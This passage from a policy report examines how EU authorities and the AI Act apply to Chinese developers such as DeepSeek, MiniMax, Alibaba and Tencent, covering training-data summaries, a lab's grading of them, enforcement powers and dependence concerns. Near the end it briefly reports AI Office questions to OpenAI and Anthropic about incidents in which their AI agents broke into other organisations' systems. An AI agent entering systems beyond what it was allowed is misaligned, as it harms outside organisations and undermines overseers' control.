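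Europe therefore has some leverage over DeepSeek, but how much depends on what an authority asks for. DeepSeek appointed a representative, put up warnings and translated its terms, which took little effort and let it keep its European users. The Korean conditions took more work, but DeepSeek was able to meet them and its app returned to the stores. In Italy, the Garante told DeepSeek to stop serving users and did not list conditions for a return. To meet Berlin's demand, DeepSeek would have had to leave the German stores, keep the data out of China or prove something that depends on Chinese law. The size of the possible fine alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's choices, since breaching the Garante's order can bring a larger fine than breaching the commitments to AGCM.

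### What the cases reveal about models

These disputes were almost entirely about DeepSeek's own service and what it did with users' data. The Garante asked about training data in its first letter, but its order did not address how DeepSeek had trained its models. The Berlin notice concerned the app. Neither authority asked DeepSeek to change or withdraw its model weights.

The AGCM case dealt most directly with the model itself. DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training on specially written questions and answers, and penalising false statements during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. But DeepSeek described much of this work as already done and set no target for how far hallucinations should fall. It had to report its progress to AGCM but did not have to let anyone test the model.

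The authorities also acted under laws other than the AI Act. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025), a comment by the law firm BDK Advokati on the hallucination case, notes that the AI Act itself would not have obliged DeepSeek to warn users about hallucinations. None of the authorities in these cases could demand the copyright policy or training summary that the AI Act requires. The cases are also weak evidence of how Alibaba would respond, because its contracts with European cloud customers give it more to lose than DeepSeek from a dispute with a European regulator.

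## What Chinese developers have signed, published and answered under the AI Act

By early December 2026, four Chinese developers (MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek) had each published a training summary for at least one model. MiniMax had also named an AI Act representative. Researchers who track the summaries had found none for Alibaba's Qwen models. In September, the Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice included no Chinese company.

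### Signatures and representatives

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. The American developer xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were not on the list. Meta was not on it either, but it has published training summaries for several models, so a company's absence doesn't show that it ignores the Act.

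In its *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), dated 22 July, the Shanghai developer MiniMax ticked "Yes" when asked whether it had signed the Code, but its name was still missing from the list of signatories seven weeks later. The European Commission warns that some signatures take time to appear, so MiniMax may have signed and been waiting for confirmation. It may also have ticked the wrong box, or meant only that it follows the Code.

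The summary is also the most likely place for a developer's AI Act representative to be made public. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a field for the representative's name and contact details. MiniMax entered Prighter GmbH, the firm that represents DeepSeek under the GDPR, but gave no address. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives a street address in Tallinn for its representative. MiniMax also named Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. as the provider of M3. Companies in Singapore use the suffix "Pte. Ltd.", so the AI Office may have to deal with a Singapore company rather than one in China.

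Kling, a Chinese video generator, may have a representative too, but the evidence is weak. Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act* shows the logos of Kling and MiniMax among its customers. Prighter also sells representation under the GDPR and several other laws, and does not specify which service Kling buys. Its list prices for AI Act representation range from €420 to €4,752 a year, so cost is unlikely to stop any of these companies from appointing a representative.

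DeepSeek named no AI Act representative in its model card for V4, and may not need one. Alibaba needs one for its API-only Qwen models, but could have appointed one without announcing it.

### How a Dublin lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for public summaries of training content and grades them. Its researchers had found only five by 12 January 2026 (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). By 7 August the total was 39, and only MiniMax's was from China (AI Accountability Lab, 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). By early December the total was 80.

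Some of that increase may reflect better searching. The lab's researchers often found the right page only by following several links or by chance, and OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. A developer that seems to have published nothing may have put its summary somewhere obscure, although under the Act's guidance providers should publish it alongside the model.

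The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary on two scales, transparency and usefulness. Transparency means the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness means people can find it, understand it and act on it, for example to enforce their copyright. The lab's *Methodology* sets out 242 questions, such as whether the developer names its crawler (the program that collects web pages). Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, and the weighted answers produce a percentage and a letter grade. A D+ starts at 40 percent, a C at 50 and a C+ at 60.

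These grades measure how much developers disclose better than whether it is true, because the researchers generally assume that a developer's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. The researchers also chose the weights by their own judgement, so a different team could reach somewhat different grades. The lab considers low-quality summaries potentially in breach of the Act, but only the Commission can rule on that.

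In its summary, which received a middling grade, MiniMax disclosed that it trained M3 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and over a million hours of video. It named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, and gave its own crawler's name, MINIMAX_UA. But it described the websites it had crawled only by type, such as "legal and government resources". A newspaper publisher could use the crawler's name to block future visits, but could not tell from the summary whether MiniMax had already trained M3 on its articles.

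The AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) criticises MiniMax's training-data summary for lacking a list of crawled domains and a full list of large public datasets. The lab gave the summary 70 percent for transparency and 49 percent for usefulness in August, and has since raised its usefulness grade from D+ to C. The summary also seems to have come late. The template instructs providers to complete it before placing a model on the market, but MiniMax says M3 entered the EU market on 1 June, about seven weeks before the date on version 1.0 of the summary.

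The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the current grades. The table below compares the Chinese developers with some American and European ones.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias (France) | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax | M3 | C+ | C |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
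| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Tencent and MiniMax did as well as Google and slightly better than OpenAI. ByteDance, which has summaries for four models, scored about the same as Anthropic. DeepSeek did worse. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, only Midjourney's and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 got a lower transparency grade, but DeepSeek's usefulness grade is the same as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The best grades went mostly to smaller European developers, so poor disclosure is common among large AI companies, not just Chinese ones.

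The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none. This list, which the lab calls preliminary, includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but no Chinese models. Their absence does not show that Alibaba, which develops Qwen, or Moonshot, which develops Kimi, has complied, because neither has a model among the 80 summaries found. In August the same researchers had complained that Chinese providers were not publishing summaries, citing Kimi K3 and recent models from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei. They have probably not yet checked the Chinese models one by one.

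Alibaba has until August 2027 to publish training-content summaries for some older Qwen models, but it should already have published one for any model it has since built from a new pre-training run and offered in the EU.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released a model card with V4 in April 2026. The card does not use the AI Office's template, and the lab still had no summary from DeepSeek in August, so the D+ grades presumably refer to a different document. But the card gives a good idea of how much DeepSeek was willing to publish at launch.

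DeepSeek described V4's architecture, size, licence and distribution in some detail but wrote little about its training data. It said the pre-training data came from public information on the internet and datasets licensed from third parties. For later training, according to DeepSeek, its researchers wrote or generated questions and answers, a small portion of which may draw on what users typed. The company named no dataset, website, data supplier or crawler. A photographer or publisher would not learn from the card whose work DeepSeek had used or how to opt out.

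DeepSeek had used much of this wording before V4, in a general explanation of how it trains its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quoted that explanation in its assessment of V3 and R1, found it uninformative, and gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquired its data.

The card also omits V4's training compute. That is probably lawful, since the Act does not require providers to publish the figure, but without it outsiders cannot tell whether V4-Pro has crossed the systemic-risk threshold.

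### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office can learn more than the public can by requesting information from companies. On 24 August it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties.

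No Chinese company is publicly known to have received or answered a request. "Asia" could equally mean Japan, South Korea or China. Mätzler, whose firm represents MiniMax, writes about the requests as an adviser to providers but doesn't identify any recipient.

More is known about two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office asked both companies about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reported in late November that the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents, and named no Chinese developer in that connection.

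The lab found the summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance after the AI Office had sent its requests, but the requests may not have prompted them. The Commission's power to fine providers had taken effect three weeks earlier, business customers may have asked for the documents, and some of the summaries may have been online before the lab found them.

### Can the AI Office enforce these duties?

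Those who expect the Act to work first cite the Commission's powers to impose fines and restrict market access, which matter most to companies that want to sell in Europe. Alibaba has a Dutch company that signs cloud contracts, and Tencent offers Hy3 to cloud customers worldwide. A large fine or the loss of European business would cost either company far more than preparing a summary of its training content.

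Customers can add to the pressure. MiniMax explains in its *Terms & Policy* that it publishes its summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU. Hosting companies also use compliance as a selling point. EUrouter's *MiniMax M3* offers the model under the heading "EU-Compliant API Access" and guarantees that data stays in the EU. That guarantee doesn't cover whether MiniMax has met its own duties. Still, a host that advertises compliance has a reason to ask developers for the right documents, and the AI Office now has a channel for businesses that build on a model to report problems with its provider.

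This pressure only works if customers know which model they are using, because a firm that does not know its accounting software runs on Qwen will not ask Alibaba for a training summary. Regulators worry that companies are adopting Chinese AI unwittingly, including through "open-source" software that depends on it (Hodge, 2026, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*).

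Sceptics also doubt that the AI Office has enough people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the Office's powers began. That is a small team to test the most advanced models of dozens of companies. Its size matters less for the basic duties, because checking whether a summary exists and answers the template's questions is fairly quick, and a university group has already graded 64 summaries.

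Collecting a fine is harder, because DeepSeek has no office or known assets in the EU, and the Commission might have little to seize if the company refused to pay. *DeepSeek One Year Later* calls the GDPR's requirement to appoint a representative an important enforcement lever, but warns of structural limits on enforcement abroad. The AI Act has a similar requirement, which does not cover V4 if the open-source exemption applies. Even if DeepSeek appointed a representative, the AI Office would gain only an address and still have no money to collect.

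Open weights weaken the safety duties much more than the duty to disclose training data, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. DeepSeek can replace a poor training summary with a better one, and everyone who uses the weights benefits. But if testers find that V4 gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, DeepSeek can fix its API and its next release, but not the copies people have already downloaded, which will still work.

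The Commission has more influence over later versions. By early December, EUrouter was offering V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek and M3.1 Flash from MiniMax. Users tend to move to newer models, so a developer that wants Europeans to adopt its next model has a reason to settle a dispute over the previous one. A developer could instead exclude the EU from its licence, which would push businesses there towards older models or other suppliers.

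### Dependence on China or on the United States

One objection to strict enforcement is that it could make Europe more dependent on American companies. If a French firm that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers had to switch to a proprietary American model, it would send its prompts to a supplier that could raise prices or end the service. Mistral and other European developers offer alternatives, but these may not be as capable or as cheap. American open-weight models may not fill the gap either. In a November report on Chinese AI, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wants.

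The main counterargument, made in the same report, is that relying on Chinese models is also dangerous. The committee describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to increase global dependence, backed by state policy and capital, and concludes that China has begun to profit from it. It warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. It also compares the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which later cost billions of dollars to remove.

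The committee is not a neutral source, since its first recommendation is to build an American alternative. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect, because a company can usually replace a model more easily than a telephone network. But the committee's concern about dependence applies to Europe too. A firm can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it relies on the developer for improved versions, and Alibaba already keeps some of its Qwen models proprietary.

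Europe can usually enforce the AI Act without having to choose between the two dependencies. If Alibaba published a training summary and appointed a representative, Europeans could keep using Qwen and would know more about it. Europe would have to choose only if a developer refused to comply, or could not make a dangerous model safe, and the Commission then tried to take the model off the market.
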